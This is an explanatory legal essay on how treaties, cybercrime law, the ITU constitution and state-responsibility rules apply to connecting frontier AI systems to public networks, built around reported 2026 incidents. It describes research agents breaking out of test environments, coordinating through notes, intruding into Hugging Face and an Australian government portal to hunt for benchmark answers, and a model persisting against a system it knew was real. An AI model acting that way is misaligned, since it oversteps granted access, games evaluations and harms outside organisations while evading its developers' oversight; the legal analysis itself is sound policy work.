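# International Law on Connecting Advanced AI Systems to Public Networks

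## What it means to connect an AI system to a public network

International law, the rules that states accept as binding on one another, has no rule made specifically for connecting AI systems to the internet, and no treaty in force mentions or forbids it. Several broader rules are still relevant. Some treaties require governments to punish computer break-ins, others deal with telecommunications, and every state has a general duty to take reasonable measures against serious harm that activities under its control may do to other states. Governments agreed on most of these rules before any AI system could break into a foreign computer without a person directing it, as one did in 2026.

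A public network is one open to the public, chiefly the internet, as opposed to one that an organisation keeps closed. Connection here means any arrangement by which an AI system can receive data from a public network or send data to it. The definition is wide because narrow channels have turned out to matter, and few people would think of a logging service, for example, as an internet connection. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, cut back the links between its research systems and the internet after a serious incident in July 2026, but kept a few for metrics, logging and authentication. It then set AI agents to attack its own defences. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining services that gave them limited forms of internet access.

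The systems discussed here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. A model on its own only turns an input into an output. It becomes an AI agent when somebody gives it tools, such as a browser or a command line, and lets it carry out a task in many steps. Its output then takes effect on other machines, some of which may belong to strangers.

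### Five routes to connection

The most familiar way to connect an AI system to a public network is to offer it as an online service, such as ChatGPT. The model runs on computers that the company controls, and users send it questions and receive answers over the internet. The model needs no access to any website for this, and the company can filter the traffic or switch the service off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places such public release last of three stages, after closed research and use by the company's employees, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

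An agent that acts on websites is connected differently, because the model itself sends requests outward. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* gives the example of Dots, OpenAI agents that browse and use apps on a person's behalf. The person who sets the task has agreed to this, but nobody has asked the website owners, who may not know that the visitor is a machine.

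The third route is publishing a model's weights. Anyone can then download them and decide whether to run the model online. Publication does not itself connect the model to a network, but it permanently takes that decision out of the developer's hands, because nobody can recall the copies. Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the victim of the July incident, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun to contain and reconstruct the attack with its own open-source models when the two companies got in touch.

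Developers also connect models to public networks when testing them before release. They run these tests in an environment meant to be closed off, but many tasks need outside software, so the environment gets a limited link outward. In OpenAI's July tests, the models could install software packages through an internal service that fetched them from public registries. OpenAI called this setup highly isolated. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of high-risk systems, disagreed. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that Khlaaf did not consider an environment truly sealed if it was allowed to connect to such a service, and that she noted nuclear plants often physically disconnect their systems from the internet. A legal rule would have to settle this disagreement in its definitions. If it banned "internet access" but let the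 developer define the term, the July environment would probably have complied on the day the tests began.

The last route is an unintended connection. In several cybersecurity tests, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment. Neither company knew of the error until Anthropic reviewed its records. A treaty that prohibited only deliberate connection would not cover such a case. Requiring developers to make sure that no connection existed would cover it, but would also hold them accountable for honest mistakes.

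These routes can overlap. OpenAI deliberately built a link for software packages, and its models obtained unintended general internet access through it.

### The incidents of 2026

The July incident began in the spring, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a dated account of it. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training environments, it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. On May 12, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service, and on May 26 an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled the next stage did not know how far it went. By July 4, the agents' activity had brought the service down. OpenAI removed the access it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed its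 cybersecurity tests. By July 8, agents were online again.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident came from that group. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. On July 11 and 12 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Many already had the answer that OpenAI's grading program accepted, but carried on because they wrongly believed that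 the program checked for something more.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it had reported it to the police but did not know whose models were behind it. A security alert went off at OpenAI on July 19. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its part on July 21. Its first statement described a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The August account attributes most of the activity to a single research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, to which OpenAI has since restricted access.

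OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. It began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, the earliest of which dated back to April. It notified the three affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

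The three incidents involved six runs, and each incident concerned a different model. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website address matched the name of a fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped of its own accord when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had a false belief about where they were and pursued the task they had been given. That is a fair reading, though less so for the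 four Opus 4.7 runs, in which the model recognised that the system was real. The six runs were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but companies now test their models so much that even this low rate was enough to harm three outsiders.

The most clearly international incident happened in June but did not become public until September. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for figures on Australia's national health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public material. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the entry at about four to five in the morning of June 19, Australian time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches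 but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives June 18, which was still the date in the United States. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), gives July 18, which looks like a mistake, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also spoke of June.

OpenAI had logged the incident by August 12 during a wider review, and on September 10 it emailed the Australian agency's address for security tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later. Albanese announced the incident on September 23, according to The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, presenting it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. On October 6, OpenAI's chief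 strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

These accounts describe an agent that visited websites as part of its research and caused trouble by what it did there, not one that escaped from a closed environment. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a fence that was not very high, which the agent climbed without being asked. The case is awkward for anyone drafting a rule, because a standard for sealing test environments would not restrain an agent whose developer lets it browse.

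Other cases were less serious or remain less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found OpenAI agents writing to a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent ties to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as evidence that the company had found out and shut the agents down. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that by October 1 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for further instances. Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own.

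On September 20 an OpenAI model got out again, this time from a training exercise that was supposed to run offline. The exercise asked it to find obscure information without the internet. It reached an outside chatbot instead, tried it out with a simple question about France, and sent 18 further requests for help with its task. An automatic shut-off failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reported. OpenAI then extended the halt to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. (This was a separate pause from an earlier one. Right after the July incident OpenAI had halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access.)

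OpenAI resumed training on October 1 under a new policy that gives its frontier models no live internet access during training. Its strongest models continually try to break the containment. For tasks that involve browsing, the company has built a stored copy of web material, which it calls an "offline world". Engadget reported that OpenAI intends to keep the policy until better safeguards justify wider access, and that it has not described those safeguards. The policy shows that a leading developer can do without a live connection during training, at least for now. It covers only one company, which can change it at will, and it does not apply to the agents that customers already use on the open web.

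### Treaties, custom and promises

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that have consented to it. To consent, a government usually signs the text first, which signals an intention to join, and later formally ratifies it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The treaty binds a state only once it has ratified, and most treaties with many parties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force for anyone. In the meantime, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. These rules appear in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which also confirms that a treaty cannot create obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. Only a few countries are home to the developers of frontier models, so a treaty on connecting AI systems to public networks could fail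 to cover those developers' systems if these countries declined to ratify it, even if a hundred other states joined.

Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow and believe to be legally required. A court looks for both the widespread practice and the belief, so habit or courtesy alone is not enough. Once a customary rule exists, it binds all states, even without a signed treaty, except those that objected persistently while it was forming. No such rule on connecting AI systems is in sight, because companies have made the decisions so far, and their conduct does not count as state practice. Even if every developer adopted OpenAI's October policy, that would not create a customary rule. Customary law does contain a few very general duties that arose without computers in mind but are broad enough to cover them.

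A political commitment is a public promise by states or companies that is not legally binding. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states from both sides of the Cold War made detailed promises on borders and human rights. Its text states that it is not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. Such promises can change what governments do, but a state that breaks one has not broken the law, and other states gain no legal claim against it. Whether an agreement between governments is binding depends on whether they meant to be bound, not on its title. Some binding agreements are called memorandums, and some non-binding ones are called accords.

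Treaties and custom place duties mainly on states, but private companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular) did the connecting in the incidents above. International law usually regulates private conduct indirectly, by requiring the parties to a treaty to pass national laws that bind companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids states to make chemical weapons and requires each of them to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing so, with criminal penalties. A company's act does not normally count as the act of its home state, so whether the United States bears any responsibility towards Australia for the Medicare incident depends on what the American government itself did or failed to do.

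People therefore looked first to national law in 2026, and they found it patchy. Booth noted that no law had compelled OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A legal analysis published by Mondaq (2026) argued that a company which switches off a model's safeguards and leaves the model some link to the internet might be liable for recklessness under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking. In 1991 an appeals court upheld a conviction under the same statute over a self-replicating program that had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from its creator. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI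 system commits the intrusion.

Albanese said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face charges under Australian criminal law. Such charges would apply one country's law to a foreign company after the damage. A treaty could require every party to impose the same duties on developers beforehand, but a developer in a country that did not join would be subject only to its own government's rules and to the courts of whichever country its agents reached.

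## What existing treaties on AI, cybercrime and telecommunications say

Four treaties bear on connecting an AI system to a public network, but the one written for AI is not in force. The two in force are a 2001 cybercrime convention and the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Both mainly concern what happens once a system is online, such as a break-in or traffic that a government wants to stop.

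### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council member states. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified it on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no other ratification and 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Even if four more ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty's waiting period would delay its start until April 1, 2027.

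Some important countries have not signed the convention, including Australia, which helped to negotiate it, and China. Like other non-European states that took no part in the negotiations, China can join only after the convention is in force and all existing parties agree to invite it.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh considers the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mostly as a signal. Governments improve their reputation somewhat by signing, while ratification may require new national rules. The convention would also set up a conference of the parties to interpret the text and monitor how governments apply it. A government that has signed but not ratified would hardly defeat the treaty's purpose by letting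 a company put a model online, since the treaty is written on the assumption that people will use AI systems.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) requires governments to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must apply all of it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private activity, they need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each party declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking other appropriate measures. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is a guide and not an authoritative interpretation, these other measures may be voluntary. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will apply the principles through its AI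 Act to companies that market or use AI systems in the EU.

If the United States ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI, it could try to meet its obligation regarding OpenAI and Anthropic with a voluntary programme. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticises the convention's scope provisions as unclear. It considers this a serious flaw because private actors develop and deploy so much of AI.

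Article 3 also excludes matters of national defence from the convention. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, whether an agency or a private company carries them out, although other international law still applies. This exception could cover a developer that tested a model's hacking abilities for an intelligence service. The explanatory report limits the exception to national security purposes, so the convention would apply to the same model once the developer offered it to ordinary customers.

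The research exception is the part of the convention most relevant to the incidents of 2026. The convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless developers test them in a way that has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI did not plan to release the model behind most of the July break-in, but its test may still fall outside the exception because it had reduced safeguards and a link to the outside, and the agents obtained another company's private data. Article 11 of the convention protects privacy and personal data. A test can meet the condition even if the developer believed the environment was sealed, because the condition concerns the test's potential effects.

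For hacking tests with reduced safeguards, the broader reading fits the convention's wording better. A government could reply that agents looking for the answers to a test posed no real threat to anyone's rights, and that almost all software testing would be covered if a remote possibility were enough. On the broader reading, the convention is the only one of the four treaties under which the isolation of a test environment helps decide whether the rules apply. The exception would cover a test that could reach nobody's data, but not the same test with an insecure network link. It is also unavailable if customers already use the model.

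Being covered would not bring very strict duties, however. Article 16 requires governments to have measures for identifying, preventing and reducing risks, including monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Article 13 calls on them to enable controlled test environments under official supervision, again as appropriate. The explanatory report mentions one safeguard that would have been useful in July, built-in constraints that the system cannot override, but suggests it only where appropriate and for systems that make or inform decisions affecting people's rights. Governments must also exchange relevant information about significant risks, including those that arise in private companies and in research, even research that is otherwise exempt.

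Article 16 also contains the convention's only reference to a ban. Each party must assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report leaves each party to decide whether a use is incompatible and whether to ban it or take a milder measure. It recommends bans only for unacceptable risks, with a review procedure so that a government can lift them later. A party that assessed the need in good faith and decided against any ban would have complied. The duty also applies to uses of AI. Letting an agent act on other people's websites is a use, but it is less clear that giving a test environment a connection for downloading software packages is one. A party may go further, because Article 22 allows wider protection than the convention requires.

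The convention could cover all five routes to connection if it entered into force. The explanatory report lists testing, supply, deployment and operation among the stages of an AI system's life, so the convention would cover online services, web agents and published weights, as well as tests that met the condition in Article 3. A government's duties would not depend on whether anyone intended the connection. But governments would only have to manage the risks, and could still allow all of these connections.

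### The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime

The Council of Europe's older treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime, has far more parties. States signed it in Budapest in 2001, and the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2, 2026. They include the United States and Australia, the two countries involved in the Medicare incident, but not China or Russia. The convention has also influenced states that are not parties, since the Council of Europe counted 134 states that had updated their criminal laws in line with it by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013.

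Article 2 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) requires each party to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". A party may narrow the offence, for example by requiring that the intruder overcome a security measure or intend to obtain data. Other articles cover damaging data, disrupting systems and helping someone else commit these crimes. Penalties must include prison for people and fines or similar measures for companies. These provisions address entry into someone else's computer, by any route, and do not apply to putting a system online.

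The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the convention says that anyone who runs a public website consents to people visiting it, and it mentions bots among the tools that are not unlawful in themselves. An AI agent that reads public pages is therefore within the law. The Medicare portal was public, but the agent also retrieved material that was not, and consent to visit a site does not cover that material. In a country that requires the intruder to overcome a security measure, a court would have to decide whether the low fence that Richard Marles described counts as one.

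Publishing weights is normally lawful under the convention as well. Article 6 covers the distribution of programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, and only if the distributor intends someone to use them for that. A general-purpose model does not meet this test, however well it can hack. A version retrained for break-ins and published for criminals might meet it, although parties may opt out of much of this article. The article also exempts tools for authorised testing and for protecting systems, which covers ordinary security research.

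Article 14 lets certain parties exempt a service provider's system from some police surveillance powers if the system serves a closed group of users, does not use public networks and is not connected to another computer system, "whether public or private". Although written for a different purpose, this test would be a stricter rule on connection than a ban on "internet access" because it also excludes links to private systems. OpenAI's July test environment would have failed the test because of its link to the internal package service.

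### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime may eventually cover countries that stayed out of the first cybercrime treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on October 25, 2025. It needs 40 parties to enter into force, according to the UNODC, the UN office responsible for it. By July 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed nearly 80 signatories but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. China, Russia, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU had signed. The United States had not, so it and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI developers, were on course to belong to different cybercrime treaties.

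The new convention's offences closely follow those of the Budapest Convention. An EU document published by EU Monitor describes the two as aligned and compatible. Article 7 again requires parties to punish intentional access without right, but lets them narrow the offence. Azerbaijan will punish such access only if the intruder broke through security measures to obtain data, or had some other dishonest or criminal intent. Under that rule, prosecutors would have trouble with an agent that simply entered a poorly protected system, even if they could show that a person had wanted it to get in.

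Article 18, on company liability, is looser than its Budapest counterpart. It requires parties, in keeping with their own legal principles, to make companies liable for taking part in the offences. The liability may be criminal, civil or administrative. Vietnam has declared that companies will face criminal liability only where its criminal code already provides for it. The treaty covers the same routes as the Budapest Convention, also indirectly, by punishing what someone does over a connection.

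The negotiating committee is working on the scope of possible protocols that would add to the text, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. A protocol could include an offence written with AI agents in mind.

### An intrusion that no human intended

Both cybercrime conventions require intent, which makes them hard to apply to nearly all of the 2026 cases. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's testers did not want Claude to attack a real company.

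Several lawyers doubt that existing hacking laws cover break-ins by autonomous AI systems. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that the basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires a person who intends to gain unauthorised access, and finds no sign of such a person in the July incident. Another commentary, on Mondaq, notes that English law does not treat an AI system as a person, and argues that a computer cannot form the intention that many offences require. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that American hacking law also assumes that a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act.

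Holding the company liable instead of its staff does not solve the problem under the Budapest Convention. Article 12 makes a company liable if a person in a leading position commits one of the offences for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person allowed somebody under the company's authority to commit one. Poor supervision is a fair description of what went wrong in July, but the offender must still be a natural person. The explanatory report refers to a company's employees and "agents", meaning human representatives rather than AI agents. If no human has committed an offence, the company is not liable under this article.

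However, the explanatory report describes the offences as technology-neutral, so that they can apply to future technologies, and it leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law. In Germany and many other countries, people can act intentionally if they foresee a result as a real possibility and accept it. Prosecutors there would ask what OpenAI's staff knew in early July, when the company resumed its tests although agents had already been online. Anyone who went ahead despite expecting the agents to get out again and attack outsiders might well have had the necessary intent. The poor communication between teams that OpenAI describes looks more like negligence.

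Anthropic's testers told Claude to break into a fictional target that they believed they were entitled to attack. It is therefore hard to say that they intended to act without right, although one could argue that they intended the access and were mistaken only about whose computer it was. The creator of the self-replicating program in the American case of 1991 was in a weaker position because he meant it to enter other people's computers.

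Intent may also arise after the access begins. If a company learns that its agent is inside a stranger's system and lets it continue because the results are useful, a court could treat the access from then on as intentional, because a human chose to allow it. This may be the most practical way to use the existing offences against developers. It depends on good records of who knew what and when, and it would give a careless company a reason not to monitor its agents closely.

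Mishcon de Reya also notes that American law would ordinarily prohibit a human from doing what the agents did in July. That is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but it does not show that anyone had the required intent. Criminal law should also be predictable, and the explanatory report says parties should draft these offences clearly enough for people to foresee what they may be punished for. Neither convention therefore requires a state to punish an intrusion that no human intended, foresaw or knowingly let continue.

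The cybercrime conventions do not prevent a country from criminalising the negligent or reckless release of a system that can cause real-world cyber harm, an offence Mishcon de Reya raises as a possibility. The Budapest offences are a minimum that national law can extend. But a country that introduced such an offence on its own might struggle to obtain suspects or evidence from abroad, because states often extradite suspects or hand over evidence only for conduct that is criminal in both countries. The conventions were meant to provide that overlap. If Australia made reckless release a crime, for example, the United States might have no matching offence.

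For now, victims may do better with a civil claim for negligence, which neither convention requires states to provide. Under English law, according to Mondaq, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, fell short of the required standard and caused foreseeable harm. OpenAI called the July incident unprecedented, which helps its defence on foreseeability. But it also said it expected such incidents to become more common, so the next developer in this position will find it much harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

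### The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union

The ITU constitution is the only one of the four treaties that already binds practically every country where companies develop frontier models. The ITU has 194 member states, including the United States and China. The constitution dates from 1992, and some of its wording suits the telegraph better than the internet, but it defines telecommunication broadly enough to include internet traffic, whether a person or a machine sends it.

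Two articles in the 2023 edition of the ITU constitution deal with stopping traffic. Article 34, which covers individual communications, allows a state to stop a private telegram that appears dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. The state must immediately notify the office that sent the telegram, unless the notice could endanger security. It may also "cut off" any other private telecommunications on the same grounds, which would include an AI agent's requests to a website, and the article does not require it to notify anyone when it does. Australia could have relied on the article to block the agent that entered its Medicare portal if Australian law gave some authority the power to do so.

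Article 35 is broader, allowing a state to suspend the international telecommunication service completely, or only for certain connections or kinds of correspondence, whether outgoing, incoming or in transit. The state must immediately notify every other member through the ITU's Secretary-General, but it does not need approval or have to give a reason. In principle, a government could suspend traffic from a particular foreign data centre to protect its own networks, or as a sanction. It could perhaps also treat the traffic of AI agents as a separate kind of correspondence, although the drafters almost certainly did not have AI agents in mind. Under Article 36, members accept no responsibility towards users for damages, so a company that lost its connection could not base a compensation claim on the constitution.

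Under Articles 34 and 35, members "reserve the right" to stop or suspend traffic, so they may also choose not to. If OpenAI's agents attacked computers in Australia and the American government left their connection open, Australia could not claim a breach of either article. Most of the duties in this part of the constitution concern keeping traffic moving. Article 38 requires members to take the steps needed to establish channels for rapid and uninterrupted international telecommunications, and to safeguard those within their jurisdiction. Article 33 recognises the public's right to use the international service.

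One provision in Article 38 comes a little closer to a duty of restraint. In it, members recognise the need for practical measures to stop electrical apparatus and installations from disrupting telecommunication installations in other countries. A lawyer might try to apply this to a data centre whose agents overloaded foreign networks. But the reference to electrical apparatus suggests physical interference, and most of the 2026 intrusions did not disrupt any network, because they relied on the network carrying the agents' traffic normally.

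The permissions can apply to each route to connection, as long as traffic crosses a border and the authorities can recognise it. A state may block an online service, a web agent or the download of a model's weights, but blocking downloads does not affect copies already in the country. The power is of little use against a test environment with an unintended connection, because people outside the company are unlikely to know that the connection exists.

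The table shows how each of the four treaties applies to the five routes. For treaties not in force, it shows the effect they would have on their parties once in force.

| Treaty and status | Online service | Agent acting on websites | Published weights | Testing before release | Unintended connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on AI: not in force, ratified only by the EU | State must manage risks and may restrict the service | State must manage risks and assess whether certain uses need a ban | State must manage risks; no duty to prevent publication | Exempt unless the test could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Same rules whether or not anyone intended the connection |
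| Budapest Convention: in force, 82 parties in June 2026 | No limit on offering the service | Reading public pages is lawful; intentional access without right is a crime | A crime only if the program is primarily for hacking and the publisher intends that use | Authorised testing is lawful; intentional access to outside systems without right is a crime | Probably no crime if no human intended the intrusion |
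| UN Convention against Cybercrime: not in force, three ratifications by July 2026 | As Budapest | As Budapest, with similar options to narrow the offence | Broadly as Budapest | As Budapest | As Budapest |
| ITU constitution: in force, 194 members | State may block traffic but need not | State may block traffic but need not | State may block downloads, which leaves existing copies untouched | State may block cross-border traffic if it knows of it | State may block cross-border traffic if it knows of it |

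## Duties that every state already has

Customary law has rules on when one state must answer to another for a break-in by a company's AI agent, a question none of the four treaties settles. A state is responsible if the law treats the company's act as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution. Otherwise, the state may still be responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures against the harm, as the standard of due diligence requires.

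### When a company's act counts as the state's

The standard text on attribution is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a group of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to write down and develop international law. Courts and governments generally accept most of the articles as customary law, although the text is not a treaty. Under the articles, a state breaks international law when an act or omission attributable to it violates one of its obligations.

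International law does not make a state answer for everything its citizens and companies do, though in theory it could have. According to the International Law Commission, this is partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

Acts by a state's organs, such as its ministries, police and armed forces, count as acts of the state when done in an official capacity. According to the International Law Commission, a government cannot avoid this by denying a body the status of an organ in its own law. Mačák points out in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* that a private group that depends completely on a state also counts as an organ. OpenAI is far from completely dependent on any state, since it chooses its own research and has private investors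 and paying customers around the world.

A company's conduct can also count as the state's if national law has given the company some public power. Examples in the International Law Commission's commentary include a security firm that guards prisoners and a railway company with its own police, though the railway's conduct counts only when it is policing, not when it sells tickets. An AI company could qualify if, for instance, a government let the company's agents decide visa applications. An agent that researches medical spending for its developer exercises no public power. A government licence for the test would not change this, because the commentary excludes activities that the law merely permits as part of general regulation. A government therefore does not become responsible for AI companies' acts just by regulating them.

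Disputes about hackers with links to governments usually depend on Article 8, which treats private conduct as a state's own if people act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In the leading case, decided in 1986, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for everything they did. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, disagreed. It required proof that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the violations took place, as the International Law Commission recounts. By that standard, a government that funds an AI laboratory or buys its products is not responsible for a test that the laboratory designs and runs itself.

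Even close involvement in a test might not make a state responsible for what an AI agent does. Suppose an intelligence agency directed a company's test of whether a model could break into a copy of a foreign network, and the agent got out and attacked a real hospital. The commentary does not attribute conduct to a state if it was only incidental to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". The commission was thinking of people, but the phrase describes what several agents did in 2026 well. The state would probably be responsible if the agency ran the test with its own staff, because a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their orders, and a court would likely treat the agent as the agency's tool. A government therefore runs less legal risk by hiring a company for a dangerous test than by doing the test itself, which is a weakness in the rules.

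Article 8 also fits AI agents awkwardly because it applies to a "person or group of persons". According to *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a post on the legal website Just Security, the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. A claimant would have to show that a state organ used the agent, or that the state directed the people who did.

### The duty to take reasonable measures

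The law has long held states responsible when they neglect to prevent or punish private crimes. In 1923, gunmen in Greece murdered the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border with Albania. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state was responsible for such a crime only if it had neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and bring the criminals to justice.

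The best-known statement of the duty comes from the Corfu Channel case. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines. In 1949 it still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the minefield, and it had not warned the ships. The court said that no state may knowingly allow the use of its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". It did not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters, but it accepted indirect evidence, since a victim can rarely gather proof on another state's territory. A government would face the same difficulty if a foreign company's AI agent entered its computers.

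A related duty, often called the no-harm rule, developed in disputes about pollution. Fumes from a smelter at Trail in Canada had damaged land in the United States. In 1941 a tribunal found that no state may permit such a use of its territory if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The case is relevant to AI laboratories because a private business did the harm and the claim was against the state where it operated.

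In July 2025 the International Court of Justice set out the duty in detail in an advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, but courts and governments give them a lot of weight. The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, which depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. As either increases, states must take more care. They need laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover private and public operators. They must also seek out the scientific information they need, assess the risks of particular activities, and sometimes notify and consult the states that could be harmed. A state may not ignore plausible indications of a risk just because the science is uncertain.

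How much a state must do depends on its capacity. The court expects more of rich states with developed institutions, and it considers which technologies are available and what they cost. Under this approach, the United States would have to do much more than a small country that hosts a data centre, but the small country would still have to do what it could.

The climate opinion sets a stricter standard for governments than the Corfu Channel judgment does. A government that neither knows nor has reason to know about a company's dangerous tests is not at fault under the judgment, but under the opinion it could be at fault for failing to set up a system to detect them. However, the opinion concerns the environment, and the court did not extend it to computers. The International Law Commission's separate articles on preventing cross-border harm, also from 2001, cover only harm through physical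 consequences. An agent would cause such harm if it shut down a power grid, but not if it only copied data.

### Which states accept the duty in cyberspace

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts through information technology. A later group explained in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end such activity. The wording resembles that of the Corfu Channel judgment, but the experts presented it as a voluntary, non-binding norm. The norm, read literally, may not cover a private laboratory's AI agent, because only states and international organisations can commit internationally wrongful acts in the strict sense.

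Governments disagree about whether a binding duty exists alongside the norm. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in an online legal guide by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, calls the matter controversial. An earlier version lists Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada as regarding due diligence in cyberspace as voluntary. The law journal article *Drawing the Cyber Baseline* adds Argentina to the states that reject a binding duty, and describes New Zealand as seriously questioning it. It notes that most states had not yet expressed a view on how international law applies online.

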